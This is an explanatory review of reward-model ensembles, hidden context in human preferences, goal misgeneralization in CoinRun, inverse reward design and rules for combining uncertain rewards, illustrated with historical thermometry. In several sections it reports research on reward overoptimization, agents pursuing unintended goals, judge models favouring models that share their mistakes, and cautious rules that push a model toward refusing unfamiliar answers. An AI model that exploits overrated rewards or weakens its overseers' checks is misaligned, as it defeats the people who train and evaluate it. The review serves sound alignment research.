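*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response from the set.

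The results can be surprising. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other two, on average | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

The reward model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A. Without C, it would score A 0.41 higher than B. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses the developers included. Every reward model that fits these labels as well as possible gives B the highest score, so the models in an ensemble would agree.

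Pooling the labels also discards information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that including this information reduces the benefit to 80 percent of users by 1 unit each and increases it for the other 20 percent by 20 units each. The average gain is 3.2 units, but four in five users prefer answers without the information, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

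Image classifiers provide evidence that models can agree where people don't. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight networks on each of two sets of images that several people had labelled. All eight networks gave the same answer, and people gave different ones, for 50.4 percent of small photographs of animals and vehicles and 33.5 percent of photographs of facial expressions.

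The figure for animals and vehicles probably overstates the problem. About 51 people labelled each photograph, and one careless click was enough to count them as divided. If each person slipped 2 percent of the time, only about 36 percent of the photographs would have unanimous labels, almost exactly the share the researchers found. Carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement, since people tended to confuse similar animals such as cats and dogs. Each face had at most ten raters, who would have to slip about 12 percent of the time to explain the disagreement about faces, so real ambiguity is a more likely explanation there.

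Other measures of uncertainty do better, at least on faces. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), an ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more data won't remove, had a rank correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among people, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.59. But the paper argues that no single number can separate a familiar face with an ambiguous expression from an image unlike the training data. A developer needs that distinction to know whether more labels would help.

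Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a more direct remedy. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, for instance a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread σ represents differences that come from hidden context, so unlike epistemic uncertainty it can remain large even with unlimited data.

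The researchers summarize the effect of hidden context with r², the share of variation in scores that the responses account for. They tested it on the data of Bai and colleagues, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. The drop shows that the method can detect a conflict that nobody had labelled. However, a second version of the model gave 0.63 for helpfulness alone. r² is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same version of the model, but it has no fixed threshold. It also counts raters' mistakes as hidden context, so a low r² doesn't show that people have different values.

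Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Their solution resembles a thermometer's two fixed points. It adds labels that state whether a response exceeds a lower threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a higher one τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two shares of "yes" labels, then

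σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose 84 percent of raters put a response above a threshold at 0, and 16 percent put it above a threshold at 1. The response then has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Another response, with shares of 69 and 31 percent, has the same mean but twice the spread.

Fang and colleagues' method improved results on four datasets in which people's preferences diverged. But raters may disagree about where "acceptable" begins, so that threshold may not be fixed in the way the melting point of ice is. The team also took its threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the labels could contain those models' errors.

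A mean and a spread can also hide a split among raters. If half the raters give a response 0 out of 10 and half give it 10, the average is 5, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings are often polarized in this way. Its reward models can learn distributions with several peaks, and did so more often for responses that people disagreed about more.

### The case for one answer and the case for several

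Realists about value can point out that people disagreed about temperature for well over a century before Thomson defined it. Anyone who concluded in 1800 that there was nothing to be right about would have been wrong. Much disagreement over responses also comes from missing information. Two raters who differ over a medical answer may agree once they read the evidence, and people who learn what a grant means to a poor student may stop objecting to a paragraph about it.

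Realists can also explain how a whole population could be mistaken. If good values are whatever people prefer, a majority that approves of cruelty can't be wrong, and the end of slavery was a change of taste and not an improvement. *Position* (2026), a paper whose full title calls for aligning AI to human aspirations instead of human flaws, proposes a non-negotiable, objective minimum standard. By the paper's own account, this would rule out a vast range of preferences that people have.

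Pluralists can answer that temperature had a test independent of anyone's opinion, since heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one. They see no comparable test for whether honesty matters more than kindness. People who know all the relevant facts also still disagree on some questions, such as how much liberty to give up for safety. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes that developers have to find a way between many sets of human values that partly overlap and sometimes conflict, and should not try to identify a single set.

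A pluralist can still reject a preference that rests on a false belief, or one that almost every set of values condemns. Realists can accept that the best answer depends on who is asking. The two sides therefore disagree least when developers can give different people different answers. In those cases, developers can split the concept of a good answer, as physicists split temperature into electron temperature and lattice temperature. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes separate reward models for different parts of a population, and methods that estimate an individual's reward function from a few choices.

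Splitting the quantity has a limit. If each person has a separate quantity defined by that person's choices, nobody's choices can ever be mistaken, which is the same difficulty operationalism has. A personal reward model still needs some way to distinguish what a user wants from what the user clicked on when tired or misled.

Splitting is also impossible when one decision has to serve everyone, such as whether a public chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. A single rule then has to combine people's different preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Shirali and colleagues on when the best single policy is the one that maximizes average reward across types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing which type of person made each comparison, which preference datasets often don't record.

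## Acting while the proxies still disagree

Developers often have to act before anyone has worked out which proxy is right, or whether there is a single right answer. Their main options are to ask a person, choose actions that do reasonably well on every score, keep to situations where the scores agree, or adopt one score as the standard.

Physicists mostly chose one thermometer as the standard by convention, first Regnault's air thermometer above 100 °C and later the International Bureau's hydrogen thermometer. This did little harm because the main gas thermometers agreed closely and nobody was trying to make their readings as high as possible. Reward models disagree more, and optimization pushes a language model towards responses that the chosen reward model overrates. If the reward model's score also defined quality, nobody could call those responses overrated. Adopting one reward model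 by convention is therefore safer for tracking progress than for training.

### A coin in the wrong place

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

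Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A fixed policy that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lay in its path. The difference may come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was visible behind the standard agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

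Their alternative, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), worked as follows:

1. It collected images from the training levels, along with whether each situation had earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward information there.
3. It compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
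4. A person looked at two images, each of which scored highly on one candidate, and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the person's choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Levels in which it got the coin |
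|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Nothing (always goes right) | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | The reward from the training levels | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | The candidate a person picked | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the candidates gained 6.3 points over the standard agent, half the gain when a person chose.

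Averaging worked here partly because an agent can achieve both goals by picking up the coin on its way to the right. If each candidate reward is 1 when the agent achieves its goal, achieving both gives an average of 1, and achieving only one gives 0.5. The minimum of the two rewards would also be highest when the agent achieves both, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more cautious rule than averaging would help.

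The result is hard to check, because ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it produces the candidates in step 3. The result also covers only one game, which researchers already knew was ambiguous. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had some practice on levels with moved coins, but practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the ACE agent turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored. Armstrong and colleagues did not train an agent on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 28 percent of levels were too difficult.

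### Other ways to deal with the moved coin

Langosco and colleagues had already found a simpler remedy. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it. But developers can do this only if they already suspect that the coin's position matters.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use an automatic search to find the levels where two goals come apart. The search looks for levels with high regret, defined as

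regret = reward of the best possible policy − reward of the current policy

Their example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.1 percent of the available reward on average, so ordinary training may never correct it. An adversary that selects mazes for high regret will pick the rare ones, where the mouse gets no reward. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible is also close to optimal for any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen.

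In experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach also needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels, so it suits a developer who would recognize the right outcome but hasn't thought of the situation. ACE was meant for new situations where no reward is available.

Asking a person works only if the agent asks in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help in levels where the coin had been moved. A second agent, trained on such levels, acted as the supervisor and supplied the next action. The first agent asked whenever its action probabilities indicated more uncertainty than was usual in its training levels.

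Help improved the results even when the agent rarely asked for it. But the agent usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an image as unusual worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the image. Asking at random moments worked about as well as using this detector, and significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its action.

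To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules for when to ask for help, using the test levels themselves. With the rule that received the raw image, the agent asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that received only the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent did not represent the coin at all.

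This is a problem for any method that relies on one agent's uncertainty. The agent had learned a single goal and could be confident about how to achieve it. Two candidate reward functions like those of Armstrong and colleagues would give different scores when the coin and the wall were in different places. Their disagreement might be a better signal for when to ask for help, although Trinh and colleagues did not test this.

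### Treating a written reward as evidence

An earlier method also kept several possible goals in play. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a designer who writes a reward function with certain environments in mind. The robot should treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants, and should expect it to be informative only about those environments. They model the designer with

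P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × V)

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in the training environment, and k measures how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. In one version, the designer gives the target 1 point, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, but forgets about lava. The training map has no lava, so the designer's choice fits a true reward that penalizes lava heavily just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava's reward. It samples many possible rewards and plans for the worst of them, which keeps it off the lava.

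In another version, two sensors both identify the terrain correctly during training, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for the lava. The cautious robot keeps to situations in which the proxies agree, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

The method avoided lava reliably when the robot had simple indicators of terrain. It still worked when the robot had only raw measurements of each square, but did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier made some lava squares look like targets before the robot had accounted for its uncertainty about them.

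Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this. A language model with the same caution would avoid an unusually good answer if nothing like it was in the reward models' training data.

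### Four ways to combine scores

Several rules can combine a set of scores into one number. The mean and the minimum are two of them. A third subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which penalizes disagreement. A fourth adds the logarithms of the scores. This gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, so one very low score pulls the total down sharply.

Suppose two reward models score three options, and the first score in each pair comes from the first model:

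| Rule | A (9, 1) | B (1, 9) | C (4, 4) | Chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.77 | C |

Every rule except the mean selects the compromise, C. With two scores, the mean minus the standard deviation always equals the minimum, but the two rules differ in larger ensembles.

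Now add 5 to every score from the second model, which leaves its preferences unchanged:

| Rule | A (9, 6) | B (1, 14) | C (4, 9) | Chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | A or B |
| Minimum | 6 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 6 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.99 | 2.64 | 3.58 | A |

All three cautious rules now select A, which the first model ranks highest and the second ranks lowest. The rules' apparent caution depended on an arbitrary choice of zero.

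The selection can also depend on the unit of the scores. If the second model's original scores were all ten times smaller, the mean would select A, the minimum would select B, and the sum of logarithms would still select C. Changing the unit can change which option has the highest mean, but moving the zero point can't, and the reverse is true for the sum of logarithms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the problem of arbitrary zero points in 2017 and solved it by measuring every reward against a reference point. Suppose that doing nothing originally scores 3 with both models. After adding 5 to all of the second model's scores, doing nothing scores 3 with the first and 8 with the second. Subtracting the scores for doing nothing gives (6, −2) for A, (−2, 6) for B and (1, 1) for C, both before and after the shift, so C has the highest minimum score in both cases.

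Negative differences have no logarithm, but the Bradley–Terry formula can turn each difference into the probability that a rater prefers the option to doing nothing. If the two models represent two independent raters, the chance that both prefer the option is 12 percent for A, 12 percent for B, and 53 percent for C. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) also adds transformed rewards, and describes the sum as a logical AND because a response has to do well on every reward. Language models trained this way had more balanced scores than those trained on a sum of raw rewards, where one score was often much higher than the other.

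Someone still has to choose the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting position, its typical behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward was available on all possible paths. Typical training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, but they expected the best choice to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to make such a robot cautious.

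For a language model, the reference could be a refusal or a typical answer from the original model. The choice matters most when the reward models disagree strongly about every new answer, because the reference is then likely to have the highest minimum reward. The language model would then refuse or fall back on its old answer, depending on which reference was chosen. Developers can discuss this default and choose it deliberately, unlike a hidden offset.

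### What caution gained in experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three of these approaches on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and used it to label pairs of responses. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on those labels. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the data, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

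Their cautious rules were the minimum and

mean − w × variance

where w sets the size of the penalty. This rule uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so large disagreements count for more.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final true score over the average single reward model by about 30 percent when the labels were clean and by about 75 percent when a quarter of them were wrong. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average even if the others score it correctly.

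Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and significantly reduced performance. Keeping a language model close to familiar responses to avoid disagreement can therefore make it perform worse, and a cautious ensemble allows it to move further.

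With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when training maximized their mean, but rose by only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. Maximizing the mean had led the language model to give responses on which the reward models disagreed more.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from caution when they used human preferences. The rules differed little, the mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was worse overall. The choice of ensemble mattered more. They used best-of-n to choose summaries and a larger reward model to judge them. Summaries chosen with the largest single reward models were judged better than the original language model's 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with the mean of five models from one pretraining run, and to 90 percent with the mean of five from different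 runs.

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random and searched through up to 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues searched through at most 64. Random label errors and a larger search both give an individual model's mistakes more influence. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for smaller reward models on the summarization task, where the scores may have varied more. None of these rules can remove a mistake that every model in the ensemble makes, and such shared mistakes are probably more common with human raters than with randomly reversed labels.

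*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain both results. It proves that when a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the original model's responses, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It also derives how fast the average of an ensemble approaches the true reward as the ensemble grows. This result supports using the mean when the members' errors differ enough to cancel.

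Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three of the rules are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −β × log( average of e^(−r/β) )

Here r runs over the ensemble's scores, and β sets how cautious the rule is. The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance rule of Coste and colleagues.

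For option A, with its original scores of 9 and 1, the cautious score is 4.22 when β is 10 and 1.69 when β is 1. Option C scores 4 in both cases, so the formula switches from A to C when β falls below about 7.7. The variance rule gives almost the same result when β is 10, but when β is 1 it gives A a score of −3, lower than either model gave it. Hahami and colleagues warn that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a number that low.

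One suggestion is to set β to the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. A strong penalty keeps the responses familiar, so the mean score is good enough, while a weak penalty calls for more caution. This rule works only if the variance reflects real uncertainty. Even then, the variance of five scores is a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 71 percent. The formula also depends on each model's zero point, except in the limit where it becomes the mean.

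### When the candidates are opposites

A compromise requires an outcome that is acceptable under every candidate goal. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that there may be none when two extrapolations are exact opposites, as in the bank balance example. If each outcome scores x under one goal and −x under the other, the mean is always zero, so it can't rank the outcomes. The minimum is highest when x is zero, so maximizing it selects outcomes that are neutral under both goals. The sum of logarithms is undefined because x and −x can't both be positive.

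Armstrong described conservative combinations as a placeholder for a fuller method, and conceded that they don't work for strictly opposed values, such as extreme suffering and human happiness. But Armstrong thinks most real conflicts are milder. Even a goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, since a world can have more of both.

Logarithms help in these milder cases because they give diminishing returns. Armstrong describes an AI that has learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether its goal is happy people or more videos. Suppose it has 10 units of resources, and each goal's value is the logarithm of what it receives. The sum is highest when each goal gets 5. If the developers are 90 percent sure that the goal is happy people and weight the logarithms accordingly, the split becomes 9 to 1. The AI still spends some resources on pointless videos,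 but both goals get something.

Armstrong also argued that arbitrary reversals tend to cancel out, because for every extrapolation in which a value suddenly reverses, there is an equally plausible one in which it suddenly doubles. Filan replied that someone could just as well average the ordinary extrapolation with its reversal and end up valuing nothing. Armstrong answered that the extrapolations need prior weights, as scientific hypotheses do. He said a sudden reversal should get little weight because it is more complicated, other human values don't behave that way, and people would say they don't want it.

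This answer works for the mean but not for the minimum. Suppose the ordinary extrapolation has a weight of 98 percent, and its reversal and its doubling have 1 percent each. The weighted mean of an outcome worth x is then 0.99x, so the reversal barely matters. The minimum doesn't depend on the weights, so the reversal can still rule out every good outcome.

Hahami and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness when the stakes are high. With β = 1 and weights of 99 percent on the ordinary extrapolation and 1 percent on its reversal, an outcome worth 1 gets a cautious score of 0.94, while an outcome worth 10 gets −5.4. The unlikely reversal counts more heavily as the potential gain grows. Developers who use a very cautious rule therefore have to remove absurd candidates first, which requires a judgement about what people value.

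They could ask people to make that judgement, but Armstrong calls this a practical stopgap for current systems and doesn't expect it to work in the long run. Armstrong also thinks choosing between candidates is easier than making sure the right one is among them. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the robot considers something close to the true reward possible from the start. In CoinRun, one of ACE's two candidates was getting the coin, so a single answer from a person was enough.

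## Errors that every instrument shares, and what optimization does to them

An error that all the proxies share causes no disagreement between them. Thermometer makers faced this problem too, and De Luc's mixing experiments show how hard a shared error is to notice.

### Seven thermometers that all read low

NYU's notes list the readings of seven thermometers in the mixture that De Luc calculated to be at 40 on the 80-degree scale. The last column shows what their errors would have been if the mixture had really stood at 38:

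| Liquid | Reading | Error if the mixture was at 40 | Error if it was at 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | −5.1 | −3.1 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 | −6.3 | −4.3 |
| Water | 19.2 | −20.8 | −18.8 |

All seven thermometers read below 40, perhaps because every one of them read too low, or perhaps because the mixture was cooler than De Luc calculated. We can't tell which from the readings, because if the true temperature were 2 degrees lower, every error would rise by 2 and the differences between the thermometers would stay the same. But the most accurate liquid depends on the true temperature. It is mercury if the mixture was at 40 and olive oil if it was at 38.

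The figure of 40 relied on De Luc's disputed assumption that water's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount by one degree, is constant. Dalton objected that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. According to the caloric theory behind his objection, shrinking reduces water's capacity for heat, so the heat it already holds makes it warmer, and the mixture had to be above 40. Mercury would still have been the most accurate, since it gave the highest reading, but its error would have been larger. If Haüy was right that the mixture was cooler than 40, lowering the figure by more than 1.8 degrees would have made olive oil the most accurate.

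Water's specific heat varies by only about 1 percent between freezing and boiling, which would change the mixture's temperature by less than a tenth of a degree. Mercury thermometers also agree well with air thermometers in this range. The mixture was therefore probably more than a degree cooler than De Luc calculated, perhaps because it had lost heat. Mercury was probably more accurate than the table suggests, though nobody in 1772 could have known this from the seven readings.

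Instruments of different designs can share an error too. The rivals of Wedgwood's clay scale agreed with one another, but several assumed that some property of a metal changes by the same amount with each degree, such as the length of a platinum bar or the heat that hot metal gives up to ice or water. In NYU's notes, two of the rival methods put the melting point of soft iron at 3988 and 3902 °F, only 86 degrees apart but both at least 1,000 degrees above the modern range of 2700 to 2900. Metals expand more per degree when they are hot, and they generally take up more heat per degree as well, so methods based on either property tend to read high together.

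### Moving an error into "quality"

Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit applies to any set of reward models. Once the models are on a common scale, each score has three parts:

score of model j = q + b_j + e_j

Here q is the true quality of the response, b_j is the model's offset for the prompt, and e_j is its error on this particular response. Now take any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero over the responses to the prompt. It could be a liking for long answers. The same score is also

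score of model j = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h)

Adding h to quality and subtracting it from every model's error changes no score. Anyone who sees only the scores therefore can't tell whether quality is q or q + h. In the example below, two reward models score three answers, and two different accounts fit their scores exactly:

| | Long answer | Medium answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
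| Score from model 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| First account: quality | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| First account: errors of models 1 and 2 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Second account: quality | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second account: errors of models 1 and 2 | +3.5, +2.5 | 0, 0 | −3.5, −2.5 |

In the first account, the models make small errors that cancel in the mean. In the second, both models reward length so strongly that they rank the answers backwards. Best-of-n picks the long answer in both accounts, though it is the best of the three answers in the first and the worst in the second. The scores have the same mean, minimum and standard deviation in both, so no rule for combining them could show which account is correct. Adding more models with the same bias toward length wouldn't help. A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about what quality can depend on.

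### Less disagreement, more risk

The size of the problem depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose there are J models, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Squaring the mean error produces J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, each divided by J², so

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With the offsets removed, the expected variance among the scores is

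expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

These two quantities always add up to σ². For models of a given accuracy, any fall in disagreement is therefore matched by a rise in the error that averaging leaves behind. With five models and σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

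A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would prefer the ensemble in the last row, which is the riskiest.

Disagreement can also be low because σ² is small. Five models with uncorrelated errors of variance 0.4 also have an expected disagreement of 0.32, but the variance of their mean error is only 0.08. A disagreement of 0.32 is thus compatible with a mean-error variance of either 0.08 or 0.68, and we can't tell which from the scores.

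Correlation also limits what extra models can add. Survey statisticians express this as an effective number,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is how many models with uncorrelated errors would give an equally reliable mean. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7.

### Checking the ensemble against an anchor

A developer can subtract an anchor from the ensemble's mean score. If the anchor measured quality perfectly, the difference would be the ensemble's error, including the part that all the models share. But real anchors have errors too. Suppose the anchor's score is q + η, where q is the true quality and η is noise with variance τ². Subtracting the anchor takes the same η away from every model's apparent error. This adds τ² to the apparent variance of the mean error but doesn't change the disagreement between models, so, as Afrin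 and Shihab point out, noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error shared by every model. De Luc's calculated 40 probably had this effect, with one mistake about the mixture making all seven thermometers seem to read low.

Two anchors can remove the noise. Let e be the ensemble's mean error and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the anchors. Comparing the ensemble with each anchor gives e − η₁ and e − η₂, and their product is

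e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of e, the last three terms average to zero, leaving the variance the developer wanted. Afrin and Shihab simulated an ensemble whose mean error had a true variance of 0.625. With noise of variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 using one anchor and 0.623 using two.

The simulated anchors were independent by construction, but two judge models may not be. If both anchors reward length exactly as much as the ensemble does, the differences are zero and the check detects no shared error. A bias shared with the ensemble makes the check too optimistic however many anchors are used, which is more dangerous than the excess pessimism that independent noise causes with a single anchor.

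Some evidence suggests that judge models do have such biases. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much more often two models make the same mistakes than their accuracies would produce by chance. They then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 other models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model scored 41 percent.

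A better pair of anchors would rely on different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the final answer and a separate judge model. Afrin and Shihab tried this pair on school mathematics problems to get a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error. The median estimated variance was only 0.017, but they had just 80 pairs of responses, so the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of settings, the guaranteed limit was no lower than the largest error possible on the scale. They calculate that a useful limit would require roughly 100,000 pairs. An anchor can still expose a large shared error with far fewer cases, because this takes much less precision than ruling out a small one.

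### What a search does to a shared error

The air thermometers that Joule and Thomson corrected all read 0.41 degrees too low at 300 °C. Measuring more furnaces didn't change the error, because nobody searches for objects that a thermometer misreads. But developers who optimize against a reward model search for high scores, and the more responses they try, the larger the overestimate they can expect to find.

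Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this for best-of-n. Suppose an ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and let v be the variance of its mean error. Leaving offsets aside, the expected amount by which the ensemble overstates the quality of its pick is at most

√(2v log K)

For K = 100, the limit is about 1.4 for the five models with uncorrelated errors (v = 0.2) and about 2.5 for the five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 (v = 0.68). With uncorrelated errors, the limit would not reach 2.5 until the search covered more than six million responses.

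The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. The variance alone doesn't justify this, since a distribution with modest variance can still include a few extreme errors. The errors on the K responses need not be independent. The search may also depend on earlier scores, but only if the assumption still holds given everything found so far. Training a language model against the ensemble can violate that condition, because it moves the responses towards regions where the scores are less reliable.

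The formula gives an upper limit, and typical results are lower. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the errors are normal and unrelated to quality. For K = 100:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the overstatement | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Expected largest error among the 100 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Expected overstatement of the chosen response | 0.5 | 1.3 |
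| Expected true quality of the chosen response | 2.3 | 1.9 |

A perfect judge would choose a response with an expected quality of 2.5. The correlated ensemble does worse than the uncorrelated one, but it still finds a response far above average, and in this model more searching always raises true quality. Correlated errors alone therefore don't explain why quality sometimes falls under heavy optimization. It can fall if, for instance, extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, so that the highest scores are mostly mistakes, or if training produces new kinds of response that all the models score wrongly.

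### Measurements on real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also measured these quantities on small reward models. A panel of four, built on three families of language model, had an effective number of about 1.5. They compared this panel with one of its members on the best of 32 responses, using two different language models to write the responses:

| | One reward model | Four reward models |
|---|---|---|
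| Overstatement, first language model | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Overstatement, second language model | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Quality lost by not choosing the best response, first | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Quality lost by not choosing the best response, second | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The larger panel improved the accuracy of the scores more than it improved the choices. A single separate reward model measured quality, so noise in its scores may have made the errors look more correlated than they are.

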